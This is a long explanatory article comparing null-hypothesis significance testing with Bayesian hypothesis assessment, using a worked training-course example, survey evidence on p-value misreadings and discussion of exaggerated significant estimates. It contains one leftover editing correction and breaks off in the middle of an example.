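# Null-Hypothesis Significance Testing and Bayesian Hypothesis Assessment

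## Two ways of judging a hypothesis with data

Null-hypothesis significance testing (NHST) and Bayesian hypothesis assessment are two methods that scientists use to judge a hypothesis from data. In NHST, a researcher supposes that a hypothesis is true, usually the hypothesis that some effect is exactly zero, and works out how surprising the data would be in that case. If the data would be surprising enough, the researcher rejects the hypothesis. In Bayesian assessment, the researcher gives each competing hypothesis a probability, or degree of belief, before looking at the data, and then uses Bayes' theorem to update those probabilities with the data.

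Significance testing grew out of the work of Ronald Fisher in the 1920s and of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson in the 1930s, and it has dominated most sciences since about the 1940s. Dienes (2011), in *Bayesian Versus Orthodox Statistics*, attributes this dominance to convenience more than to argument, since significance tests had better-developed applications at the time and researchers found them easier to use. Free software has since made Bayesian calculations easy as well, but research habits have changed less. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, still call NHST the usual tool for deciding whether an effect is real.

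### Fifty people and a training course

One small set of numbers is enough to show how both methods work. Fifty people take a training course and sit the same test before and after it. Their scores go up by different amounts, and a few go down. Measure every gain in standard deviations, the usual unit for how much individuals differ, and suppose the researchers know from earlier work that individual gains have a standard deviation of exactly 1. The average gain is 0.283. (A real study would want a comparison group, since people often do better the second time they sit a test. Ignore that here.)

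An average of 50 gains varies much less from sample to sample than a single person's gain. Its typical variation, the standard error, is 1 divided by the square root of 50, or 0.141. The observed average is therefore 0.283 / 0.141 = 2.0 standard errors above zero (z = 2.0). The question is whether the course had any effect.

Both methods require a statistical model, which is a set of hypotheses that each give a probability to every possible result of the study. In the model used here, each person's gain is a random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on the course's true average effect. That unknown average effect is the model's parameter. Each value it could take is one hypothesis, and the null hypothesis is that it equals zero.

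The rival claim, that the course has some effect, does not fix the centre of the curve. Neyman (1977), in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, draws the same distinction with a coin. "The coin is fair" is what he calls a simple hypothesis, because it gives an exact probability to every run of heads and tails. "The coin is biased" is composite, because it gives no exact probabilities until someone specifies how biased the coin is. "The course has some effect" is also composite, which causes Bayesians a good deal of trouble.

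We can also hold the data fixed and vary the hypothesis. The likelihood is the probability of the observed average as a function of the true effect. (For a continuous measurement it is strictly a probability density, but only ratios matter here.) The observed average of 0.283 is most probable if the true effect is also 0.283. It is about 0.31 times as probable if the true effect is 0.5, and 0.135 times as probable if the true effect is zero. So the data are about 7.4 times as probable under the best-fitting effect as under no effect.

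A high likelihood does not make a hypothesis probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) gives an example adapted from Fisher. A student claims to be able to taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first, and gets five cups out of five right. The hypothesis with the highest likelihood is that the student is right 100% of the time, but few people would believe that after only five cups.

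### Bayes's theorem

The likelihood is the probability of the data given a hypothesis. People usually want the probability of the hypothesis given the data, which can be very different. In Dienes's example, the probability that you are dead, given that a shark has bitten your head off, is 1, but the probability that a shark bit your head off, given that you are dead, is close to zero.

Bayes's theorem gets from one to the other. Write H for the hypothesis, D for the data, and read the vertical bar as "given":

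P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before taking the data into account. P(D | H) is the likelihood. P(D) is the overall probability of the data, found by multiplying each hypothesis's likelihood by its prior and adding the results. P(H | D) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the data.

For a worked case, take the medical test in Rohde (2004), in *Statistics, Likelihood and Evidence*, a set of lecture notes on the foundations of statistics. The test comes back positive for 95% of people who have a certain disease and for 2% of people who don't. Suppose that 1% of the people who take it have the disease, and that one of them, chosen at random, tests positive. The posterior probability of disease is

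(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99) = 0.0095 / 0.0293 = 0.32

Of 10,000 people who take the test, 100 have the disease, and 95 of those test positive. The other 9,900 are healthy, and 198 of them test positive. That makes 293 positive results, 95 of them from people with the disease.

A positive result is more likely to be correct when the disease is more common among those tested. If 10% of them have the disease, the posterior probability of disease after a positive result is 84%. If the prior is below about 2.06%, a person who tests positive is still more likely to be healthy.

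The theorem also has a shorter form that is often easier to use. Odds are the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of the other, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the ratio of the two likelihoods. Here the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.02 = 47.5. With prior odds of 1 to 99, the posterior odds are 47.5 to 99, which is a probability of 32%, as before. The likelihood ratio is a property of the test and is the same for every patient.

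No school of statistics objects to this, because the prior in the medical case comes from counting patients. According to the encyclopedia entry *Statistics, Foundations of*, Fisher accepted Bayes's method only where observed frequencies supply the prior. The schools disagree about cases where no such frequencies are available.

### Frequencies and degrees of belief

Probability can mean a frequency in the world. A fair die lands on six one time in six over a long run of throws, and this is a physical property of the die, like its weight. Neyman jokes that the credit for discovering such properties should go to the first crook who loaded a die, who must have noticed that its frequencies were stable enough to make money from.

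Probability can also mean a degree of belief. Someone who says it will probably rain in Canberra this week is expressing their own confidence, because this week happens only once and so has no long-run frequency of rain.

On the frequency reading, the probability of the null hypothesis about the training course can only be 0 or 1. If the study were repeated a thousand times with fresh groups of 50, the sample average would vary but the true effect would stay the same, so there is no long run in which it is sometimes zero and sometimes not. Neyman (1937), in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*, gives a starker example, the thousandth decimal of pi. Nobody had computed it in 1937, but for Neyman it was still a fixed quantity, so the probability that it was any particular digit could only be 0 or 1. The average income of people living in London in 1935 is also a fixed quantity, even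 if no one ever calculates it.

A frequentist can assign probabilities to the behaviour of a procedure. In the example of the five cups of tea, a student who is guessing gets all five right with probability 1/32, or about 3%. So if researchers test students all over the country and conclude that everyone with a perfect score has a special palate, they will wrongly credit about 3% of the guessers with one. This error rate is guaranteed whatever anyone believes beforehand about the students' abilities. It does not determine what share of the students with perfect scores were guessing, which also depends on how rare the talent is, as in the disease example.

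A Bayesian uses a degree of belief as the prior probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets this probability at 1/3 for the student having the talent, which it defines as being right three times in four. Identifying five cups correctly then raises the probability to 243/307, or about 79%. The 1/3 does not come from a survey of students. A more sceptical person who starts at 1% would correctly calculate about 7% from the same five cups.

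This bothers people, and I think reasonably so is the wrong thing to

(Correction: please delete the unfinished sentence just above. The paragraph should read as follows.)

Many people dislike a method that lets two careful researchers reach such different conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes the most permissive Bayesians as requiring only that beliefs obey the rules of probability and change in line with Bayes's theorem when evidence arrives. Someone can meet both requirements and still believe absurd things. Stricter Bayesians also require, for instance, that beliefs match known frequencies.

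The frequency interpretation also has problems. If someone tosses a coin once and then melts it down, its frequency of heads is either 0 or 1, however well balanced it was. Each election or war happens only once, yet it seems meaningful to call one outcome more likely than another. Some frequentists accept that their theory does not apply to single events. Richard von Mises, whom Neyman quotes with approval, wrote that the theory had nothing to do with the probability of another war between Germany and Liberia.

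Neyman was less troubled by the rivalry than many who came later. In a footnote to the 1937 paper, he compares theories of probability to Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometry. He says that several can be legitimate at once, even if they contradict one another, and that choosing between them is partly a matter of taste.

### Royall's three questions

Arguments about statistical methods often go wrong because the two sides want answers to different questions. The statistician Richard Royall distinguished three such questions: what should I believe, how should I act, and how should I interpret these observations as evidence? The philosopher Deborah Mayo lists them in *Breaking the (Royall) Law! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014), a post on her blog, Error Statistics.

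The medical test shows how different the answers can be. With 1% of patients ill, a positive result raises the probability of disease to only 32%, so the doctor should believe that the patient is probably healthy. Treatment may still be the better choice, if leaving a sick person untreated does more than about twice the harm of treating a healthy one. The result is also evidence that the patient has the disease, and Rohde points out that this holds whatever the prior and whatever the harms.

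The difference between evidence and belief is even clearer with a pack of cards. Suppose one card drawn from a shuffled pack is the four of clubs. That card is 52 times as probable from a pack made up entirely of fours of clubs as from a normal pack, so by the likelihood ratio it is strong evidence for the trick pack over the normal one. But someone who was 99% sure that the pack was normal, and who thought every kind of single-card trick pack equally likely, should still be 99% sure, because the draw rules out the other 51 trick packs and moves all their probability onto this one.

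The posterior measures belief in a hypothesis. To measure evidence, Royall uses the likelihood ratio alone, and Rohde offers a scale for it. Suppose one urn holds only white balls and another is half white and half red. Drawing three white balls in a row with replacement favours the all-white urn by a factor of 8, which Rohde calls moderately strong evidence. Five in a row gives 32, which is strong. The course data have a likelihood ratio of 7.4, slightly weaker evidence than three white balls, even for the effect size that fits them best. The Bayes factor, discussed later, extends the ratio to composite claims such as "the course has some effect".

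It is harder to say which question significance testing answers. Neyman and Pearson built their tests to answer the question about action. Neyman calls the aim "inductive behavior", in which the researcher decides which mistake would be worse, picks a rule that rarely leads to it, and follows the rule. Fisher wanted the p-value to measure evidence, and most researchers who report one today read it that way. Royall, in *Neyman-Pearson theory*, objects that textbooks justify this use with a theory that doesn't cover it. Mayo disagrees with Royall about what evidence is. In her view, the quality of evidence depends partly on how often the method that produced it would mislead researchers, and a likelihood ratio leaves that out.

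### The course, judged both ways

A significance test of the course data needs a threshold, usually 0.05. A Bayesian assessment needs a prior probability that the effect is exactly zero. Because "some effect" is composite, it also needs a prior for how large the effect is if there is one. The table's prior for effect size is a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation (the "spread") of either 1 or 0.5. The smaller spread puts more prior probability on small effects.

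| | Significance test | Bayesian assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 50 people, average gain 0.283, z = 2.0 | 50 people, average gain 0.283, z = 2.0 |
| Further input | Threshold of 0.05 | Prior probability of zero effect, and a spread for the effect otherwise |
| Result | p = 0.046 | Posterior probability of zero effect: 0.50 (prior 0.5, spread 1); 0.37 (prior 0.5, spread 0.5); 0.80 (prior 0.8, spread 1) |
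| Verdict | Reject the null hypothesis | None built in |

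## What a p-value and a significance test tell you

To find the p-value for the training course, we assume that the course does nothing and that the rest of the model is right. The average gain of 50 people would then vary around zero from study to study, with a standard error of 0.141. About 2.3% of such studies would give an average of 0.283 or more, and another 2.3% would give −0.283 or less. Adding the two gives p = 0.046, the probability under these assumptions of an average at least as far from zero as the one the researchers saw.

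Both directions count because the researchers would also have wanted to know if the course made people worse. If they had decided beforehand to test only for improvement, the p-value would be 0.023. Seeing the data first and then testing only the observed direction also halves the p-value, but Häggström (2017) calls this a cheap trick in *The need for nuance in the null hypothesis significance testing debate*.

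What the researchers may conclude from 0.046 depends on whose theory of testing they follow.

### Fisher's test

Fisher's test has one hypothesis, the null, and the p-value measures the evidence against it. A small p-value means that either the null hypothesis is false or something rare has happened.

*Confusion Over Measures of Evidence (p's) Versus Errors (α's)* (Hubbard and Bayarri, 2003) presents Fisher's views largely in his own words. He called 5% a "usual and convenient" threshold but was equally willing to use 2% or 1%, and he used the threshold mainly to decide which results to ignore. He regarded a fact as experimentally established only when a well-designed experiment rarely fails to give a significant result, so one significant result was not enough. He also considered any opinion formed from a test provisional.

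On this reading, the course result justifies a second study and some doubt about the null hypothesis. It can't justify accepting a particular rival hypothesis, because the test doesn't contain one. Cousineau (2025), in *There are no alternative hypotheses in tests of null hypotheses*, argues that this is still true of NHST, and that people who add an alternative hypothesis and a power analysis are using a different procedure.

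Fisher's account has a gap, though, because somebody has to decide what counts as "extreme" data. Researchers who suspected that the course made people more unequal would look at the spread of the gains instead of the average, and would get a different p-value from the same 50 scores. Neyman argued that anyone who designs a good test must have some alternative in mind, perhaps without noticing.

### Neyman and Pearson's test

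Neyman and Pearson added an alternative hypothesis to the test. A researcher can then make two kinds of error, rejecting a true null hypothesis (Type I) or accepting a false one (Type II). The researcher sets alpha, the probability of a Type I error, before collecting data, and then chooses the test with the lowest probability of a Type II error. Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when an effect of a stated size exists.

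For the course, a test with an alpha of 0.05 rejects the null hypothesis if the average gain is above 0.277 or below −0.277. The test detects a true effect of 0.4 in 81% of studies, but a true effect of 0.2 in only 29%. Researchers who care about effects as small as 0.2 would need nearly 200 people to reach 80% power, and it's much better to know that before running the study.

The observed average of 0.283 is just above the cutoff, so the researchers reject the null hypothesis. An average of 0.8 would have led to the same report. Neyman wrote that rejecting a hypothesis means only that the rule prescribes a certain action, and that it does not imply believing the hypothesis is false. He and Pearson doubted that any test could by itself give valuable evidence about one particular hypothesis. They could guarantee that, over a long run of valid tests, the rule would wrongly reject no more than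 5% of true null hypotheses.

Fisher accepted that this suits quality control, where a factory repeatedly makes the same kind of decision. He thought it a bad model for science because scientific opinions, unlike decisions, can be revised.

### How the two tests became one

Most researchers learn a mixture of Fisher's approach and Neyman and Pearson's. They state a null hypothesis and an alternative and set alpha at 0.05, as Neyman and Pearson would, but rarely work out the power. Then they compute a p-value and treat it as Fisher's measure of evidence, and often as an error rate too. Hubbard and Bayarri call the result an anonymous hybrid, because textbooks usually teach it as a single agreed method without saying where its parts came from. The psychologist Brian Haig, in *Tests of Statistical Significance Made Sound* (2017), calls it an "indefensible amalgam".

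Gerd Gigerenzer, another psychologist, calls the routine the "null ritual". Researchers always test a hypothesis of no effect without saying what their own theory predicts, use 5% as the cutoff, and accept their own theory if the test rejects the null hypothesis. Journals helped entrench the ritual. According to *From Inference to Ritual*, Austin Bradford Hill, one of the founders of the modern randomised trial, complained in 1965 that some editors returned papers because they had no significance tests.

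The hybrid procedure omits part of each approach. Neyman and Pearson's guarantee about error rates is useful only to someone who has thought about power and about which mistake would be worse, and the hybrid leaves out both steps. Fisher expected researchers to weigh a p-value alongside everything else they knew, and a fixed cutoff discourages that.

It also encourages people to read the p-value as an error rate. Suppose a study gives p = 0.001, and the researchers announce that their chance of a false alarm is one in a thousand. They would have rejected the null hypothesis at any p-value below 0.05, so the false alarm rate of their procedure is 5%, however small the p-value from this one set of data.

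The statistician Erich Lehmann was more hopeful. In *The Fisher, Neyman-Pearson Theories of Testing Hypotheses* (1993), he argued that the two theories complement each other in practice despite their philosophical differences, and that a unified approach could keep the best of both. He admitted that the theory had no clear principles for choosing the right framework. Still, the practical part of his case looks right, because a researcher can choose alpha and the sample size as Neyman and Pearson advise and then report the exact p-value as Fisher would. Hubbard and Bayarri recommend against even this, because they think readers will mistake the p-value for an error rate despite any warnings.

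### The confidence interval

So far the researchers have tested only an effect of zero, but they can run the same test on any other effect size. The 95% confidence interval contains every effect size with a p-value above 0.05. For the course, it extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimated effect of 0.283, from 0.006 to 0.560.

The interval is much more informative than the verdict "significant". The lower end is an effect so small that nobody would pay for the course. The upper end, more than half a standard deviation, would be excellent for most training. The data don't show which is closer to the truth.

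The 95% is a long-run guarantee of the kind Neyman described. If researchers keep computing intervals this way from valid models, 95% of the intervals will contain the true effect. This does not mean that the true effect has a 95% probability of lying between 0.006 and 0.560. For a frequentist, that probability is 0 or 1 because the true effect is a fixed number, like the thousandth decimal of pi.

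### What else the numbers rest on

The p-value and the confidence interval both depend on the whole model. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the p-value as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if every assumption were correct, including the null hypothesis. A small p-value suggests that something in the model may be wrong, but it can't identify which part.

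For the course, the other assumptions include these:

- Individual gains have a standard deviation of 1.
- One person's gain has no connection with another's.
- Nobody left the study because they were doing badly.
- The researchers planned on 50 people, and would have run the same analysis whatever the data looked like.
- They would have reported the result even if the p-value had been large.

Some of these assumptions matter a lot. If the true standard deviation is 1.2, the p-value rises from 0.046 to about 0.095. If instead people took the course in classes of ten, and classmates' gains are slightly correlated (0.1) because they share a teacher, the p-value is about 0.15. The assumption that gains follow a bell curve matters less here, because averages of 50 people's gains follow one quite closely even when individual gains don't.

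Häggström describes a study where the last assumption on the list failed. Its title stated that changes in paternal grandmothers' early food supply had influenced cardiovascular deaths among their granddaughters. The p-value was 0.016, but the researchers had tested 24 combinations of food pattern, grandparent and sex of grandchild. If none of the 24 had an effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value that small would still be about one in three.

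Finally, the hypothesis tested may not be the one people care about. This study has no comparison group, so the average gain could be above zero just because people were taking the test again. The p-value could then be tiny, with all the statistical assumptions met, even if the course taught nothing.

### Compatibility and coin tosses

Because the p-value depends on every assumption in the model, Greenland and colleagues suggest reading it as a measure of how compatible the data are with the entire model. It ranges from 0 for complete incompatibility to 1 for a perfect fit, and 0.05 has no special meaning on this scale.

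The scale is hard to read, though. The gap between 0.90 and 0.9999 means almost nothing, while the equally wide gap between 0.10 and 0.0001 means a great deal. Rafi and Greenland (2020), in *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science*, propose converting p-values into coin tosses. Imagine checking whether a coin favours heads by tossing it a few times, and getting heads every time. One head is no surprise. Ten in a row, which a fair coin gives about once in a thousand tries, would be very suspicious. The surprise value, or S-value, is the number of heads in a row that would be as improbable as the p-value:

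s = −log₂(p)

A p-value can be expressed in bits of surprise, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads once. A p-value of 0.05 is 4.3 bits, slightly more surprising than four heads in four tosses. P-values of 0.06 and 0.03 are about 4 and 5 bits, so they differ by about one bit.

Rafi and Greenland also want researchers to report these numbers for several hypotheses instead of only for zero. Here they are for the course:

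| Supposed true effect | p-value | Bits of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.046 | 4.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| 0.283 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 3.0 |
| 0.566 | 0.046 | 4.5 |

The data are exactly as inconsistent with an effect of 0.566 as with no effect. Anyone who takes the study as strong evidence that the course works should take it as equally strong evidence that the effect is smaller than 0.566.

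Bits measure evidence against a hypothesis, never for it. If the average gain had been exactly zero, the p-value for the null hypothesis would have been 1, but the p-value for an effect of 0.2 would still have been 0.16, which is less than three bits of evidence against that effect. The study would have been too small to tell the two hypotheses apart.

This reading is the safest available, but it's quite weak. It leaves out how well any rival hypothesis explains the data, and the next argument goes wrong through the same omission.

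### Why improbable data don't make the null hypothesis improbable

Cohen (1994) describes in *The earth is round* how he thinks most users of significance tests reason. They conclude that the null hypothesis is very improbable because the data they observed would be very improbable if it were true.

This reasoning resembles a valid argument. If the null hypothesis made the data impossible, seeing the data would refute it. Cohen points out that the argument is no longer valid when "impossible" is replaced with "improbable". The reasoning relies on confusing the same two probabilities as in the shark example, a mistake known as the fallacy of the transposed conditional.

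The best-known counterexample is about the US Congress, and Cook (2011) gives figures for it in *Significance testing and Congress*. Every member of Congress has to be a US citizen, but only 535 of about 309 million Americans were members, or fewer than two in a million. An American is therefore almost certainly not in Congress, but it doesn't follow that a person in Congress is almost certainly not American.

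If the null hypothesis is that a person is American, and the data are that the person sits in Congress, the p-value is about 0.0000017, far below any threshold that psychologists or doctors use. The argument that the person is therefore probably not American fails because it leaves out how probable the data are if the null hypothesis is false. That probability is zero, since foreigners cannot sit in Congress, so membership is conclusive evidence that the person is American, even though few Americans are members.

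Häggström objects that this isn't the logic of significance testing. Testers rely on Fisher's sound argument that either the null hypothesis is false or something rare has happened. As p-values shrink, keeping the null hypothesis means accepting ever bigger coincidences, until it becomes untenable. When the journal *Basic and Applied Social Psychology* banned NHST in 2015 because it doesn't give the probability of the null hypothesis, Häggström said the editors had attacked a straw man.

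He is right that the either/or is true, even in the Congress example, where a rare thing did happen. But the step from "a big coincidence" to "untenable" works only if some available alternative makes the data much less surprising. In the Congress example, giving up the null hypothesis means accepting something worse than a coincidence. Most experiments do have a suitable alternative. If the course has an effect of about 0.28, for example, the data are just what we would expect. A smaller p-value then goes with a greater advantage for the best alternative, but that advantage is smaller than the p-value suggests. At a p-value of 0.046, the data are only 7.4 times as probable under the best-fitting effect as under no effect, although the p-value may sound like odds of about 21 to 1 against the null hypothesis.

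Hubbard and Bayarri attribute part of the exaggeration to the definition of the p-value. The researchers observed an average of exactly 0.283, but the p-value covers every average at least that extreme, including unobserved ones such as 0.5 or 0.8 that would have been much stronger evidence against the null hypothesis.

To get the probability that the null hypothesis is true, we also need a prior. In the Bayesian column for the course, that probability is 0.37, 0.50 or 0.80, depending on the prior, although the p-value is 0.046 in each case.

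### How many significant findings are false

Another common mistake is to assume that if everyone tests at the 5% level, about 5% of significant findings are false. Simple counting shows why this is wrong.

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, and 100 of the effects are real. Their studies have 80% power, so they detect 80 of the 100. The other 900 null hypotheses are true, and at an alpha of 5% the researchers wrongly reject 45 of them.

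| | Real effect | No effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not significant | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 125 significant findings, 45 are false, which is 36%. The arithmetic is the same as for the disease test, with real effects in place of sick patients. In symbols, if φ is the share of null hypotheses that are true,

false share = αφ / (αφ + power × (1 − φ)) = 0.045 / 0.125 = 0.36

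The false share differs from alpha because it is a percentage of the 125 significant results, while alpha is a percentage of the 900 true null hypotheses. If half of the 1,000 tested effects were real, the false share would be about 6%. With only 100 real effects and 20% power, it would be 69%.

These figures cover every result below 0.05, but results close to 0.05 are more likely to be false positives. Hubbard and Bayarri report that in simulated drug trials where half the drugs work, about half of the results with p near 0.05 typically come from drugs that do nothing. They put the minimum at about 22%, assuming real effects are as likely to be harmful as helpful.

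A stricter threshold lowers the share of findings that are false. In 2017, Daniel Benjamin and colleagues proposed a threshold of 0.005 for claims of new discoveries. In the example, that would cut the false findings from 45 to between 4 and 5. Power would fall from 80% to about 50%, so the researchers would find about 50 of the real effects instead of 80, and about 8% of their findings would be false.

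*Statistical Significance Revisited* (Machete, 2026) collects the objections to this calculation, several of them from Mayo. Nobody knows φ for a real field, and Machete doubts that anyone could measure it. The formula also treats power as a single number, although power varies with effect size. Above all, it bases a hypothesis's probability on how many others in its group are true, and a frequentist doesn't accept that as a fact about the hypothesis being tested.

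These are good reasons not to quote 36% as the share of findings in psychology or medicine that are false. But the counting is only arithmetic, and a frequentist can do it too. Even without an estimate of φ, it shows that a 5% alpha doesn't keep the share of false findings at 5%.

### How often people misread p-values

*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how researchers, students and professionals interpret these statistics, with more than 15,000 participants in total. Misunderstanding was common in every group.

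The most influential survey of how researchers interpret p-values is Michael Oakes's, from 1986. He gave 70 academic psychologists a result with p = 0.01 and six false statements about it, including that the test had given the probability of the null hypothesis. Between 60% and 86% of the psychologists agreed with each of three statements, and very few recognized that all six were false. In 1995 Ruma Falk and Charles Greenbaum asked 53 psychology students in Israel a multiple-choice question about what a significant result means, and only 13.2% chose the correct answer, "none of these".

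Haller and Krauss put Oakes's questions to 113 people in German psychology departments in 2002. All 44 students made at least one mistake, as did 35 of the 39 psychologists who didn't teach statistics and 24 of the 30 people who taught it.

In a survey in Sweden, Lytsy, Hartman and Pingel (2022, *Misinterpretations of P-values and statistical tests persists among researchers and professionals*) asked 75 doctoral students and 64 statisticians and epidemiologists what a result of p = 0.024 implies about the null hypothesis and the alternative. Only 10.7% of the students and 12.5% of the professionals answered both questions correctly. The professionals were less likely than the students to think that the result disproved the null hypothesis (9.4% against 24%), but more likely to think it showed that the null hypothesis was improbable (73.4% against 53.3%). People who had just read about a trial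 of a homeopathic treatment did better than those who had read about an unspecified treatment, perhaps because they found it easier to remember that a significant result can be wrong.

Another common error is to think that p = 0.01 means a 99% chance that a repeat of the study would also be significant. According to *From Inference to Ritual*, Gigerenzer found this belief in 20% of psychology instructors who taught statistics, 39% of other instructors and 66% of students. Even if the first study estimated the effect exactly right, the chance of a significant repeat after p = 0.01 would be only about 73%. For the training course, the chance would be 52%.

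The surveys also have problems. Lytsy and colleagues' review describes one that asked what a p-value is and offered three answers, all wrong, one of which the researchers had marked as correct. Other surveys counted it as correct to conclude from p = 0.001 that a difference is not due to chance. The Swedish questions did not offer the answer "the null hypothesis is less probable than it was", which many Bayesians would often accept. The exact percentages therefore deserve some caution, but the statements in Oakes's survey are false, and researchers have found the same errors with many different questions over decades.

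### The 2016 statement and the defence of p-values

In 2016 the American Statistical Association took the unusual step of issuing a statement on p-values. Its six principles, in paraphrase, are:

1. A p-value can indicate how badly the data fit a specified model.
2. It does not measure the probability that the hypothesis is true, or that chance alone produced the data.
3. Nobody should base a scientific conclusion or a policy decision only on whether a p-value passes a threshold.
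4. Proper inference requires researchers to report fully what they did.
5. A p-value does not measure the size of an effect or the importance of a result.
6. By itself, a p-value is not a good measure of evidence about a model or hypothesis.

The first two principles are consistent with Greenland's reading, and the third rules out routine use of the hybrid. The sixth is hard to reconcile with Fisher, who introduced the p-value as a measure of evidence. It isn't a call for abolition, though. Patra and Jha note that a task force set up by the association's president stated in 2021 that p-values and significance tests remain valid tools when researchers apply and interpret them properly.

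Häggström's defence is similar. He doesn't deny the misreadings, and lists most of them himself, but he blames practice and training. He points out that teachers of statistics take great pains to warn students about the transposed conditional. To critics who seem to think that computing a p-value is always a conceptual error, he replies that they would then have no way to work out how large a study must be, because that requires calculating how often chance would produce a misleading estimate, which amounts to calculating a p-value. Other critics would allow the calculation but ban it from published papers, which he says asks scientists to hide their reasoning. He agrees that reporting a study with only a p-value is not acceptable, and thinks almost every professional statistician would say the same.

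Some Bayesians see value in significance tests. In *Some issues to consider*, a section of their statistics textbook written in the voice of "an unrepentant Bayesian", Navarro and Foxcroft tell students that the tests give sensible answers most of the time if people use them responsibly. They consider thoughtlessness the biggest danger in statistics.

This is a good argument against banning p-values, but it is less convincing as a claim that better training will solve the problem. In the German survey, 20% of the statistics teachers and none of the students got everything right, so training does help. But the other 80% of teachers still made a mistake, and in Sweden the professionals barely did better than the doctoral students. Greenland and colleagues, who favour teaching these methods better, admit that no interpretation of a p-value is simple, intuitive, correct and foolproof all at once.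 *Against NHST*, an online summary of the criticisms, quotes Cohen's simpler explanation at length. He thought researchers want to know the probability that the null hypothesis is true so badly that they persuade themselves the test provides it.

Switching to confidence intervals helps a little. In Fiona Fidler's studies of Australian students, 39% took a non-significant result to mean "no effect" when they saw it as a significance test, and 13% did so when they saw it as a confidence interval. But people misread intervals too. In 2014, Rink Hoekstra and colleagues gave 562 Dutch students and researchers six false statements about a 95% interval, and only about 2% recognised all six as false. The experienced researchers did no better than the students.

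## What accept-or-reject thresholds do to research results

If the course's average gain had been 0.270 instead of 0.283, the p-value would have been 0.056, and the researchers would not have rejected the null hypothesis. Nearly everyone who uses the 5% rule knows that this is arbitrary. Every cutoff, including speed limits and exam pass marks, treats some nearly identical cases differently. Worse, significance thresholds lead people to see differences between studies that may not exist, and they make published effects look bigger than they are.

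### Significant in one study but not in another

Most researchers would ignore a p-value of 0.2 and take a p-value of 0.005 as strong evidence. The blog post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares two such results, whose z-scores of 1.28 and 2.81 are only 1.53 standard errors apart. If they come from two identical experiments, the standard error of the difference between the estimates is √2 times that of either one, because both are noisy. The gap is then about 1.1 standard errors of the difference, and two runs of the same experiment will differ by at least that much by chance about 28% of the time.

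Andrew Gelman, a statistician and political scientist at Columbia University, gave a simpler example in a blog post, *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, and in a 2006 paper with the statistician Hal Stern. One experiment gives an estimate of 25 and another an estimate of 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first estimate is 2.5 standard errors from zero (p = 0.012) and the second is one (p = 0.32). This isn't enough to conclude that the treatment worked in the first experiment and failed in the second, though researchers may be tempted to do so and then look for the reason.

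But the difference between the estimates is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1. That is about 1.1 standard errors from zero (p = 0.29), and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −13 to 43, so the data don't show which experiment had the larger effect.

Researchers sometimes conclude that two effects differ because one has a p-value below 0.05 and the other doesn't. Gelman had seen a leading political scientist make this mistake in a talk and a psychologist make it in a paper. *Homosexuality and the number of older brothers and sisters* (2006) discusses a case that reached the newspapers. Anthony Bogaert had found that men with more biological older brothers were more likely to be homosexual, and *Science News* reported that no other sibling characteristic, such as the number of older sisters, showed a link. To show that brothers matter and sisters don't, a researcher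 has to estimate the difference between the two effects and its standard error.

### Why significant estimates are too large

Suppose the true effect of the course is 0.2 and many teams each test it on 50 people. Their average gains will scatter around 0.2 with a standard error of 0.141. Some teams will overestimate the effect and others will underestimate it, but the mean of all their results will be close to 0.2.

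Now suppose that people hear only about the significant results. As before, a team needs an average gain above 0.277 to reach significance, and only 29% of teams do. A team that estimated the true effect of 0.2 exactly would not be among them. The average estimate among the significant results is about 0.37, or 1.8 times the true effect.

The exaggeration comes entirely from selecting significant results, not from cheating or mistakes in the analysis, and it's worse when the true effect is smaller. If the course's true effect were 0.05, significant estimates would be 6.7 times too large on average. If it were 0.4, they would be only 1.1 times too large, because most estimates of an effect that size are significant, so the threshold removes few of them.

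The exaggerated estimate can also make the next study too small. A team that believes the estimate of 0.37 will calculate that it needs about 58 people for 80% power. If the true effect is 0.2, the study will have only about 33% power and will probably fail to replicate a real effect. Many published findings did not hold up when other teams repeated the studies, and Gelman (2017) attributes part of this replication crisis to researchers using significance tests to study small effects with noisy data.

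### Errors of sign and size

In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) propose that researchers estimate how misleading their significant results are likely to be. They use two measures that Gelman and Francis Tuerlinckx introduced in 2000. A Type S error is a significant estimate with the wrong sign, such as a significant loss from a course that helps people. A Type M error is a significant estimate that exaggerates the size of the effect. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect.

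If D is the true effect (taken as positive), s is the standard error, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then at the 5% threshold

probability of a significant result with the right sign = Φ(D/s − 1.96)

probability of a significant result with the wrong sign = Φ(−D/s − 1.96)

Power is the probability of a significant result with the correct sign plus the probability of one with the wrong sign. The Type S error rate is the second probability divided by power, so it is a share of significant results, not of all studies. Gelman and Carlin estimate the exaggeration ratio by simulation. They take D, the assumed true effect, from earlier research because the study's own estimate would bring its exaggeration into the calculation.

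Their main example is a 2007 paper by Satoshi Kanazawa, who used a survey of 2,972 Americans to study whether attractive parents have more daughters. Interviewers had rated the respondents' looks on a five-point scale. Among first-born children, 56% of those with the most attractive parents were girls, compared with 48% of the rest. The difference of 8 percentage points had a p-value of 0.015, which implies a standard error of about 3.3 points.

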